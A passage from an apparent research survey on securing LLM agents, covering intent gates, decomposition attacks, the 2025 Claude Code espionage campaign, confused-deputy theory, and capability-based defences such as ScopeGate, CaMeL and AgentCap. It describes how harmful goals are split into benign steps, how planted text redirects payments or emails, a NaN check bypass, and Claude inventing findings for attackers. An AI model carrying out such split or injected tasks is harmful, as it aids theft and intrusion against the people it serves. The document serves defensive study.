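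Both methods stopped nearly every attack, so they differ mainly in how much legitimate work they let through. Ma and colleagues attribute this difference to the format of the answer, which they say was the only thing that differed, but the prompts in their appendix differ in other ways too. The MetaPermit prompt includes a long explanation that tool results are untrusted and may contain injected instructions, and it defines every possible answer. The prompt for the direct verdict is a few lines long and has no such warning. Some of MetaPermit's advantage may come from better instructions.

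Written rules also improve consistency only modestly. Ma and colleagues submitted 50 proposed calls 20 times each. MetaPermit reached the same verdict all 20 times for 42% of the calls, compared with 32% for the direct verdict. The rules always produce the same verdict from the same answers, but the model gave the same five answers all 20 times for only 6% of the calls.

Ma and colleagues got a stronger result when they passed 95 harmful calls straight to MetaPermit, along with planted text containing the rules and instructions to give answers that would satisfy them. MetaPermit refused all 95. The planted text lowered the model's estimate of the risk in 17% of the calls, but it never changed the answers about the tool or its inputs to ones that would allow the call. An attacker has to change several answers at once, and anyone investigating a wrong decision can see which answer caused it.

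### What an allowed action can carry

Sinha and Zaharia concede a limit that applies well beyond Omnigent: "Intent constrains which actions run, not what flows through the allowed ones." In their data-quality example, the planted note could have asked for customers' phone numbers in the summary. Posting a summary is part of the job, so the numbers could go out with it. A person has to approve the post and might notice them, but if the owner changed the dashboard's verdict from "ask" to "allow", the intent policy would no longer stop the post. Omnigent has other policies for this, including a block on personal data and the session-risk score that Sinha and Zaharia describe in *Blocking Slow-Burn Attacks*.

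In Ameur and colleagues' main test of IntentFlow, none of the 134 attacks that tried to change a recipient, attachment, participant, file path or network address succeeded. Of the 32 attacks on content and similar fields, 24 succeeded, all by altering the subject of an email, the description of an event or the text of a file. These were the only successes among the 200 attacks, but the overall rate of 12% matters less because it depends on how many attacks of this type the benchmark includes.

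IntentCap leaves the same opening. Its rules let the PDFs supply the text of the GitHub issue, because the user wanted their contents reported. Hidden text in one PDF could presumably lead the agent to include confidential rows from the other. The issue would go to the repository the user chose, and if that repository is public, anyone could read those rows.

### Hijacked agents, straying agents and dishonest users

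These designs are strongest against a hijacked agent, because they can compare the attacker's step with the user's honest request. In the customer list example, the employee asks only for a quality check, so an intent certificate would hide the tools for copying and inviting. IntentCap would search the employee's words for the outsider's address and not find it. Neither design has to recognise the planted note as an attack.

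Permissions derived from the request help less when the agent strays on its own. If it decides by itself to bring in a contractor, the invitation falls outside the request, just as a hijacker's would. But agents also stray by misreading what the user wrote. In *Intent Contracts*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent maintenance requests, many of them ambiguous about which items the user meant. In a version of the test where each request made clear which environment it concerned, they compared four main arrangements. Under each, 40% to 49% of the runs that changed anything changed a wrong item. All of these errors followed references to a range, such as a user's old jobs within a span of ticket numbers, and none followed an exact identifier. A check that relies on the same ambiguous words can't determine which jobs the user meant.

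Malicious users are the hard case, and most of the designs exclude them from the start. Zheng and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't control the user's selections, and Ma and colleagues assume a benign request that the attacker can't alter. Zhu and Wang list malicious users among their threats, but they mean people who try to get more access than the standing policy permits. The policy stops those people with or without a certificate. Their definition leaves out employees who already have enough access to do harm.

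All these systems treat the request as the standard and look for actions that depart from it. If the request itself is the attack, the harmful action matches it, and a more accurate reading of the request only makes the permissions fit the attack more closely. If the malicious employee again submits the three steps as separate jobs, each request produces a certificate for exactly that step. Zhu and Wang's system sends invitations to a reviewer for review and requires a named recipient, but the reviewer sees one invitation to the address that the employee specified. MetaPermit's rules would allow the invitation outright because the request is clear, the tool serves it directly and the inputs fit. When those conditions hold, a high risk doesn't change the verdict.

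Making these permissions short-lived helps against hijackers but not against the malicious employee, who gets a new permission with each request. An IntentCap lease for one issue ends with that issue, and Zhu and Wang suggest letting a certificate expire once its action is complete, so a hijacker finds no leftover permission to exploit.

An intent that the owner fixes in advance is more robust, since the employee can't rewrite it. If the data-quality agent may only read tables and post summaries, no wording of the request will give an outsider access to the folder. But the company in the example uses one agent for checking, copying and sharing, so the agent's owner would have to permit all three.

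## The objection that harmful goals can be split into harmless steps

The malicious employee who gets the customer list out through three separate jobs never makes a request that an intent gate would refuse. Critics generalise from cases like this one. Their argument has four premises:

- An intent gate judges one step at a time against the purpose stated for that step.
- Some harm comes from a combination of steps, none of which does harm alone.
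- For at least some harmful goals, a person can find steps that each fit an innocent purpose.
- That person can write the declarations, or can word the requests from which software derives them.

It follows that every step can pass while the whole does harm. If a_i is the tool call at step i and d_i is its declared purpose, the gate enforces

fit(a_i, d_i) = 1 for every i

whereas harm is a function of the whole sequence, H(a_1, …, a_n). Even a gate that never misreads a purpose leaves H open.

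The objection establishes only that harmful goals can be split into harmless-looking steps, not how many can be or how often an agent would carry out all the steps. It applies best to a malicious user, who chooses both the steps and the wording. An outsider who hijacks an agent can split a goal too, but every step must fit a job that someone else requested. A straying agent has no plan to hide, though its steps can still add up to harm by accident.

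### Where the argument can fail

Some goals include a step that no innocent purpose would explain. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) gives an example from database work. Inserting rows is routine, but a safety filter readily refuses an instruction to insert a backdated row into an audit log. If a plan requires such a step, checking steps one at a time may be enough to stop it. However, the user may be able to take that step elsewhere. For instance, once the outsider can open the shared folder, the gate can't control what happens to the customer list.

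The argument also fails if the gate checks the steps together, as an approver does when one plan covers the whole job. Software can check for suspicious combinations too. In a case study in *ToolGuardian* (2026), a policy allowed an agent to use a database tool and a GitHub tool separately but not in sequence, because that would have put database records into an update on an outside service. Both this kind of policy and monitors built to catch decomposition need information about earlier steps, which a user can withhold by spreading the steps over several sessions or accounts.

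A missing permission can also stop a plan. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about credentials, such as keys and passwords. If the system withholds a credential when it assigns a task, the agent can't misuse it during that task, however well it reasons. Splitting the plan into more steps doesn't help if one step still needs that credential. In the customer list example, though, the agent has every permission the plan needs.

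### Origins in research on chatbots

Researchers first made the argument about models that only answer questions. In 2023 Glukhov and others argued that no way of censoring a model's answers can ensure safety, because a user can assemble a forbidden result from permitted parts. Two papers tested the idea in 2024.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied how a user can split a harmful task between two models. The user gives the difficult but harmless part to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful part to a weaker model that rarely refuses. In one experiment, each of 300 coding tasks called for a program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded on 43% of the tasks. Alone, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded, and Llama 2 70B succeeded on 2% or 3%, depending on whether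 it received the task whole or in parts. Other pairings gained less. For example, Mistral 7B succeeded on 24% alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus. The exact rates are uncertain because another model, GPT-4, graded the programs.

The capable model wrote only sound code, so its refusal training worked as intended. But the experiment doesn't show that every step of a harmful plan can be harmless, because the weaker model's part was openly harmful. The more relevant lesson for an intent gate is that it may control only some of the steps.

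Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, dropped the openly harmful part. They measured harm as the information that a questioner gains over many answers, even if each answer is acceptable. Their tests used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. An attacking model put related questions to a larger model, and they compared its confidence in the correct option before and after. They define the leakage as

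IIL = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

where IIL stands for "impermissible information leakage". The ratio alone would treat a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by the final confidence corrects this. With natural logarithms, the first rise scores about 1.98 and the second about 0.02.

With Mistral-7B as the attacker, splitting leaked an average of 0.95 on the biology questions. A standard jailbreak, which tricks a model into giving a forbidden answer, leaked an average of 0.43. Splitting also set off the safety filter less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. On the chemistry questions, splitting leaked an average of 0.48 and the jailbreak 0.32, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

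Glukhov and colleagues also calculated that if a filter limits the leakage from each answer to ε, then k answers leak at most kε, plus a term for how the answers depend on each other. To keep the total low, the provider has to tighten the limit on each answer as the number of questions grows. Their sample defence gives the real answer only some of the time and otherwise returns a blank, so it becomes less useful to honest users in proportion to how often it withholds answers. They compare this with data privacy, where removing names from a dataset did not protect people because combinations of other details still identified them. An intent gate does not track total leakage, so it applies the same test to the hundredth call as to the first.

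In a more recent study, *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model turn each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral-looking questions. They then put the questions to eight models, each in a separate session. The models answered 90% of the questions without any refusal, refused 7% in part and refused 3% outright. GPT-5.2 partially refused most often, at 19%, yet its combined answers still compared well with other models' in usefulness for the harmful goal. A model can therefore detect a risk and withhold some information but still provide enough to help with the harmful goal.

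Within the Qwen and Gemma model families, larger models tended to give answers that were more useful once combined, according to a panel of four AI judges. Liao and colleagues offer a partial explanation in the form of a bound:

|R(n) − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

R(n) is the risk that k answers from a model of size n combine into something forbidden. R* is the same risk for an ideal model that has learned its training data perfectly, and Δ measures how far the real model falls short of that ideal on the permitted questions. As models improve, Δ shrinks and R(n) must approach R*. The risk is then substantial only if the pieces are already scattered through the training data.

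### DecompBench

The fullest evidence on agents that act comes from DecompBench, a benchmark Kothamasu and colleagues built for this purpose. They started with a catalogue of 335 tool actions that are neutral in themselves, such as querying a database or posting a message. They also wrote 101 templates by hand for harmful tasks, each a graph of abstract steps in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. Filling the templates with actions from the catalogue produced 253 tasks in eight categories of harm. Financial crime and tampering with audit records together make up almost half of the tasks.

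The design has four requirements:

- the task as a whole is harmful;
- no single action completes it;
- each step is harmless when seen alone;
- the task is too difficult for a weak model without safety training.

To check how hard the tasks were, Kothamasu and colleagues gave all of them to a small Llama model with its refusals removed. The model refused none of the tasks but failed to complete any.

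Kothamasu and colleagues then tested seven agents in a simulated workplace with a database, a code-hosting platform, file storage and chat. The agents received each harmful task either as a single request or as a series of subtasks written by a language model, six on average. The researchers cleared the conversation history after every subtask to imitate a user who works from several accounts, so the only link between subtasks was what earlier ones had left in files and databases.

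A task counted as a full success only if it passed every checkpoint, such as whether a particular database row existed. Fixed rules decided three quarters of the checkpoints, and GPT-4o helped judge the rest.

| Agent | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Full success, whole task | Full success, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
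| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

For six of the agents, the refusal rate fell from 88.3–96.4% to 5.5–16.6%, while the full success rate rose from at most 2.8% to 42.7–68.3%. Refusals fell this much even though refusing any one subtask counted as refusing the whole task, which gave the agents about six chances to refuse instead of one.

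Qwen3-Coder-30B is the exception. It refused fewer than a quarter of the tasks when given them whole, yet splitting them still doubled its success rate. Besides hiding the harm, splitting evidently turns a long job into short ones that a weaker agent can manage.

When a split task fell short of full success, the cause was usually an execution error. Refusals accounted for 2.8% to 32.1% of these failures, depending on the agent. In the rest, the agent made a mistake, such as sending a malformed command, losing a value between steps or writing an unconvincing forged record. Of 198 such failures by GPT-5-mini, 57% first went wrong in the last third of the sequence.

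Relying on errors like these for protection would be risky, since agents generally make fewer of them as they improve. In the table, however, the larger models GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 succeeded less often than GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The larger models refused more split tasks, and Kothamasu and colleagues, based on their reading of the records, also attribute the lower success to overthinking. Each larger model was run only once.

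DecompBench can't show how many harmful goals split well, because its designers built every task to be splittable. They also ran three of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, an older benchmark whose harmful tasks come from collections not designed for splitting. The effect of splitting was still large, though smaller than on DecompBench. Refusal rates fell from 20–55% to 7–24%, and success rates rose from about 30% to 45–51%.

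The main experiment also didn't include a condition in which the agent kept its history, so it's unclear how many refusals would have returned if the agents had remembered the earlier subtasks.

### The odds of six passes in a row

To check whether the subtasks looked harmless, Kothamasu and colleagues gave all 1,522 of them, without the rest of each task, to three guard models, which are language models that screen requests for harm. The guard models labelled about 97% of the subtasks benign. A human annotator agreed with 95% to 99% of the labels in a sample of 150.

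If each of six steps passes with probability 0.97, and the results are independent, all six pass with probability

0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83

A check that flags only 3% of steps would interrupt about 17% of six-step plans and about 31% of twelve-step plans, because each added step is another chance for a flag.

The results may well not be independent, because a task with one suspicious step may have several. About 46 of DecompBench's 1,522 subtasks (3%) were flagged. If each belonged to a different task, 207 of the 253 tasks (82%) would pass with no flags. If the flags were concentrated in about eight tasks, 97% would pass. The 83% figure is therefore near the bottom of the possible range.

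The 0.97 figure is the rate at which guard models found the wording harmless. An intent gate checks something different and would have a different rate. The figure also isn't the probability that an attack succeeds. An agent can fail at a step that every check allows, and a provider might examine the whole account after one flag, but a user whose step is refused can reword it and try again.

A stricter check would also interrupt more honest work. To interrupt half of all harmful six-step plans, it would have to flag about 11% of steps, since 0.89⁶ is roughly 0.5. If those steps resemble ordinary work, the check would flag ordinary steps about as often and interrupt about half of all honest six-step jobs. DecompBench contains no honest jobs, so it can't be used to measure how often this would happen.

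### The 2025 espionage campaign

Attackers have used splitting outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

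The attackers' software divided the operation into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and passed them to instances of Claude. The attackers also lied about the purpose, claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and telling Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing.

The lie matters because it helped make the steps look harmless, which is the role the argument gives to splitting. Searching a network for weaknesses can look suspicious, but it is a normal part of a security tester's job. A broad enough false purpose can make suspicious steps seem to fit. Anthropic's account doesn't separate the effects of the two techniques, so it is unclear from this campaign how far splitting alone would have got.

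Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the important transitions, such as moving from exploring a network to breaking in. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the software around Claude, and that this was the hardest part. He estimates that the operation would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

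Outside experts had little to check. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations look for the same intruder. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that readers couldn't tell which tasks the AI had really accelerated, or how often people had to step in.

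Claude's safeguards did not stop the campaign at first. Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained, which is a property of the whole sequence. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

Other attackers have combined the same two techniques. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, reported that the security research group Talos read attackers' prompt logs and found that split tasks and claims of ownership got past AI safeguards.

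### From refusals to intent gates

All this evidence concerns models and filters that decide whether a request looks harmful. An intent gate decides whether a tool call fits a declared purpose, so it can block a call that looks harmless and allow one that looks harmful.

The gate may be stricter than a guard model. If an operator has declared that an agent is for reviewing code, a guard model would classify a subtask that reads the salary table as harmless, but the gate would refuse it as outside the declared purpose. DecompBench tasks use 2.6 services on average and as many as seven, so some would probably fail against such a gate. Kothamasu and colleagues tested the agents with their default safety settings and didn't try a gate of this kind.

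The gate may also be more lenient, because it doesn't check for harm. In DecompBench each subtask reaches the agent as a new request, so permissions derived from requests would cover it, just as they cover the malicious employee's three jobs. Zhu and Wang's tests of their intent certificates couldn't have revealed this problem, because a series of requests would score perfectly as long as the calls matched the requests, even if together they caused harm.

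The percentages therefore don't transfer to intent gates, but a gate's decisions also depend on how much of the plan it receives. The same agents refused about nine in ten harmful tasks when given the whole task, but carried out most of the pieces when given one at a time. A gate that receives one call and one purpose has no more information about the rest of the plan than those agents had when given a single piece.

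The main result of *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) is a formal limit on permission checks, but the paper also reports a small experiment that comes closer to testing a gate directly. An agent was given a calendar task in which it could gradually disclose more than the user had agreed to. It disclosed too much in 22 of 60 runs with no guard, in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, and in none with a guard that tracked the total disclosed. A second model never disclosed too much in any of the three setups, so how often the problem arises depends on the agent as well as the guard.

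## Limiting what an agent can do, whatever its purpose

A user who splits up a harmful plan gets past an intent gate by controlling the gate's input. Capability security, which dates back to operating systems of the 1960s, avoids this problem by leaving stated reasons out of the decision. Each program receives only the authority its task needs. An agent without the authority to invite outsiders to a folder can't do so for any purpose, whether collaboration, an audit or theft. Purpose matters only when somebody decides what authority to grant.

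### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

The best-known argument for this approach comes from an accident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy (1988) describes it in *The Confused Deputy* and calls his account "nearly true", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, which it wrote to a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.

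SYSX also contained the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL for writing because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects each one. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler for each new one. The code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct and became dangerous only when the staff added the licence.

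According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and couldn't keep them apart. It was supposed to write statistics under the licence and debugging output under the user's permissions, but it "had no way of expressing these intents". Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. This would have prevented the accident, but some applications soon needed more than two, and the command didn't cover authority over things other than files.

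"Intents" here has a narrower meaning than declared intent. The compiler needed to indicate which permission it was using, but nobody needed to know why the user wanted the output.

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, defines the problem formally. Let U be the user, D the deputy (the program acting for the user) and (o, r) an operation o on a resource r. Priv(U) and Priv(D) are the sets of operations that each has permission to perform. D is a confused deputy if four conditions hold:

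1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U);
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D);
3. U sends D a request;
4. D performs (o, r) as a consequence of that request.

The user had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did. When the user supplied that name, the compiler overwrote the file. The definition doesn't mention motive, so it would also cover a user who typed "BILL" by mistake.

### Joining a resource's name to the right to use it

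The accident was possible because the file name came from the user but the permission came from the licence. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call permission that a program uses without selecting it "ambient authority". They compare it to a door that opens by itself when an authorised person walks up. In Unix, for example, a program names a file, and the system checks whether the account running the program may open it. Many agents use their tools in much the same way. The model writes an address or the name of a table, and the software behind the tool supplies the credentials.

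A capability combines a resource's name with permission to use it. In Hardy's remedy, the compiler holds a capability for STAT, and the user must supply a capability for the debugging file instead of just its name. The compiler uses each capability for its own kind of output. Users who aren't allowed to write to BILL have no capability for it, so they can't make the compiler write to it, and nobody has to maintain a list of forbidden file names.

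Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority". They contrast it with access control lists, which record who may use each resource. A list can show that the compiler may write to BILL, but not whose request the compiler is carrying out. Separate keys don't solve the problem if a program tries every key it holds until one works, because it may use one person's key for another person's request.

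Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that even this remedy is incomplete. Capabilities can prevent an attacker from choosing which resource a deputy writes to, but not always from choosing what it writes there. In one example, a program with proper access to a protected location copies in a value from a place the attacker controls. They compare this to an attack on a database through a web server. The attacks that changed email subjects and file contents under IntentFlow exploited the same gap. To close it, Rajani and colleagues track where each value came from.

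### Passing on less authority, and taking it back

Capabilities also make it possible to control how permissions spread. *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965) describes a design in which a program that starts a subordinate computation can give it a copy of a capability with specified rights, such as reading but not writing, and can later remove that copy.

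This is attenuation, and it works only if the recipient can't manufacture a stronger capability. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), accordingly define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket". Gallo writes the rule for a chain of programs or agents as

C_{i+1} ⊆ C_i

where C_i is the set of permissions available at step i. If a coordinating agent may read and edit a table but passes on only the right to read it, no later agent in the chain can regain the right to edit.

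Gallo adds that holding a permission shouldn't be enough to use it. An agent working on two jobs might use a permission from one for the other, making it a confused deputy again. Gallo therefore ties each permission to the chain of requests it came with. Similarly, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) limits an agent to the unexpired permissions that everyone in its chain of delegation holds.

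Miller and colleagues use a design that David Redell described in 1974 to explain how a capability can be withdrawn. Critics have argued that this is impossible because the holder keeps the token. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to a file. She gives him a capability for a small forwarding program that passes his requests to the file, and she keeps the power to switch the program off. When she does, Bob still has his capability but can no longer use it to reach the file. If he has passed it on to Ted, Ted loses access too.

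They also explain how to confine authority to a group of programs. In the systems they favour, one program can pass a capability to another only if it already has a capability that lets it communicate with that program. If no capability connects a group's members to anyone outside, they can't pass their permissions out of the group, whatever they do among themselves. Someone can check this by tracing the connections, without predicting what the programs will try to do.

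### Why an agent that reads can become a confused deputy

An agent is in the same position as the compiler whenever it acts on text written by someone with less authority. Suppose a payment agent reads a supplier's invoice that contains a hidden instruction to send money to a new account. The supplier has no right to move the company's money, but the agent does. The hidden instruction is the request, and if the agent pays, all four of Gallo's conditions hold.

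The problem is harder to fix in an agent. Hardy's compiler had one piece of code for statistics and another for debugging output, so its programmers could assign a capability to each. A language model processes the user's request and the supplier's invoice together, so even if it had a separate capability for each, it could use the wrong one. The designs below therefore don't leave authorization to the model that reads the untrusted text.

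Gallo's definition doesn't cover every harmful agent. If a malicious employee already has the right to read, copy and share the customer list, the first condition fails, because the agent does nothing the employee couldn't do by hand. If an agent takes a harmful action that nobody requested, the third condition fails. Narrow permissions can still limit the damage in both cases, but only if the agent lacks the necessary authority altogether.

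### Default checks in three agent frameworks

In June 2026, the independent security researcher Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of three software packages for building agents in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Zuvic examined whether any of them, by default, checks that the specific values in a tool call are authorized before running it.

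None did. All three limit which tools an agent can call. Mellafe Zuvic calls this "capability gating", using "capability" more loosely than Hardy does. LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the inputs have the right form, and runs the tool. LlamaIndex also looks up the name, and if no such tool exists, it tells the model but doesn't record a security event. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and can use a key with restricted rights. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, currency or customer the model supplies. Checking an input's form can confirm that it looks like an account number, but not that the money should go to that account.

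These defaults are documented, and they leave it to developers to add a check or require a person's approval. The audit covers specific versions of public code, so it doesn't show what Stripe's own servers check or how many companies run agents without further protection.

In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic measured how often a model attempts an unauthorized call when planted text presents the call as part of the task. The average was 60% for 12 cheaper models and 19% for 15 flagship models. Rates varied widely within each group, and all the scenarios came from one researcher. The test ran in a sandbox and counted attempts, not successful thefts. Still, the results suggest that a company choosing a cheaper model for routine work has more need of a separate check.

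### ScopeGate's five checks

Mellafe Zuvic's proposed remedy is ScopeGate, a reference monitor that doesn't use a language model. The operator writes its policy in advance, and no part of it may come from a model. This rule is stricter than the ones for Zhu and Wang's intent certificates and IntentCap's leases, which a model can draft.

In the main example, an online merchant's agent has a tool for changing the account that receives the merchant's income. The policy lists one verified account, `acct_MERCHANT_001`. Planted text leads the model to request a change to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. ScopeGate applies its checks in this order:

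1. **Scope:** the tool must appear in the policy. The payout tool does, so the call continues.
2. **Authorization:** every restricted value must be on its approved list. The attacker's account isn't, so ScopeGate refuses the call here.
3. **Money ceiling:** the amount of a payment or refund must be a finite number between zero and the limit.
4. **Idempotency:** a call that changes something may need a trusted key identifying that request, which helps prevent the same payment from going through twice.
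5. **Default deny:** ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error.

In a simulated payment system, Mellafe Zuvic sent the same call through LangChain's default route and through ScopeGate. The call changed the account when it went through LangChain, but ScopeGate blocked it.

ScopeGate also refused all 48 calls in a set designed to get past it, including calls with account names that contained invisible characters or lookalike letters. This set had exposed an error in an earlier version, which checked whether the amount exceeded the limit. "NaN", a special value meaning "not a number", never counts as greater than a limit, so a call with that amount passed. The current version requires a finite number within the permitted range.

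In another test, a model had 40 attempts to get past ScopeGate and was given the reasons for each refusal. The model produced 29 unauthorized calls, all of which ScopeGate refused, as well as nine malformed calls and two legitimate ones. ScopeGate also stopped ten unauthorized payouts attempted by Latam-GPT, a model developed for Latin America, and allowed ten legitimate calls by two other models.

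Ten legitimate calls are too few to show how often ScopeGate would obstruct ordinary work. Even if they were a random sample, the result would be compatible at the 95% confidence level with ScopeGate wrongly refusing up to 26% of legitimate calls. The small number of attacks matters less for the account check, because comparing an account with a list containing only one account gives the same result every time unless the code has an error. But more testing might reveal another mistake like the one with NaN.

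The approved list also doesn't stop income from going to the wrong approved account, a limitation the tests don't address. If one agent serves two merchants and both of their accounts are on the list, planted text could redirect the first merchant's income to the second merchant's account, which would pass the authorization check. This is Hardy's problem on a smaller scale, because the permission belongs to the agent and isn't tied to the merchant it is serving. With capabilities, each merchant would supply the right to use its own account.

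### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) proposes CaMeL. CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which one language model plans the work and another reads untrusted material. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and tests it on newer models.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. A planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program that retrieves the notes, has a second model summarise them, and sends the result. The second model has no tools. The program handles the notes and the summary as variables, so the planning model never reads them. A hidden instruction in the notes can corrupt the summary, but it can't add another email to the program.

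Fixing the program's steps doesn't protect the values it uses. If the program has to find the colleague's address in the notes, planted text could supply the wrong one. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its origin and who may read it, and carries the labels through later calculations. Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities, though they describe data and aren't tokens like Hardy's. Before each tool call, the software that runs the program checks the labels against the operator's policy, which might forbid emailing anything derived from private data to someone who isn't allowed to read that data.

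An attacker can still influence choices that the program leaves open. If the program pays an invoice only when it is overdue, a false date in the invoice could trigger the payment. The guarantee is that untrusted data can't introduce a step that the planning model didn't write.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL originally stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of the tasks. However, writing a whole program takes longer than choosing a tool, and *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight filters.

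In October 2026 Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents delegate work to each other. They built a system with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator never treated that instruction as a command, but its program pasted the summary into the message it sent to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message, including the planted instruction, as its user's request and planned the extra email.

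Their solution is to send instructions and data separately. The planning model in the receiving agent reads only the instructions, and the data arrive as variables that it can't read. They tested this on a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, using 949 attack cases for each model and arrangement. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate instructions and data |
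|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The strongest models resisted nearly all of these attacks without CaMeL, so the benchmark no longer shows much about how CaMeL helps them. But Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large study in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model tested. CaMeL's guarantee about the plan would hold against such attackers too, because it doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

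On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks involving several agents, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Sending instructions and data separately reduced completion by another 3.2 points on average. All these tests ran without data policies, so they measure the effect of fixing the plan but do not test the labels.

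### AgentCap: a token for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, November 2026) introduced AgentCap, a system closer to Hardy's remedy. An agent needs a signed token for each kind of action and resource. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money permits one call and expires after 30 seconds, and the receiving account must have support in trusted text, such as the user's request.

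The agent must also declare an intent from a fixed list, which ties the token to a purpose the operator has approved. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't treat the declaration as evidence of good faith, because the model supplies it.

The operator can also forbid combinations of permissions. For example, a policy can prevent an agent from holding a token to read sensitive data and a token to contact outsiders in the same session. A program checks the policy for dangerous combinations before the agent starts work. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the program found no way for an agent to hold both kinds of token at once. It also found that nobody could delete a customer record, because the policy both required and prohibited the same combination of permissions.

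On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. The completion rate for ordinary tasks fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Each setup was run only once, and the people who wrote the policies had read the benchmark's task descriptions, so the policies may fit those tasks better than a company's policies would fit its daily work.

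Some of the attacks that still succeeded sought only a false or harmful text reply, which involves no tool call for AgentCap to block. In others, the policy didn't restrict the value that the attacker changed, or didn't mark the field that value came from as untrusted. The tokens can't make up for omissions in the policy, which people have to write for each set of tools.

### Cutting the path to the customer list

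In the customer list example, the data move from the table to the shared folder, then to the outsider. Each step requires a permission, and if the agent lacks it, the step fails, whatever purpose the employee declares and however many days pass between the jobs.

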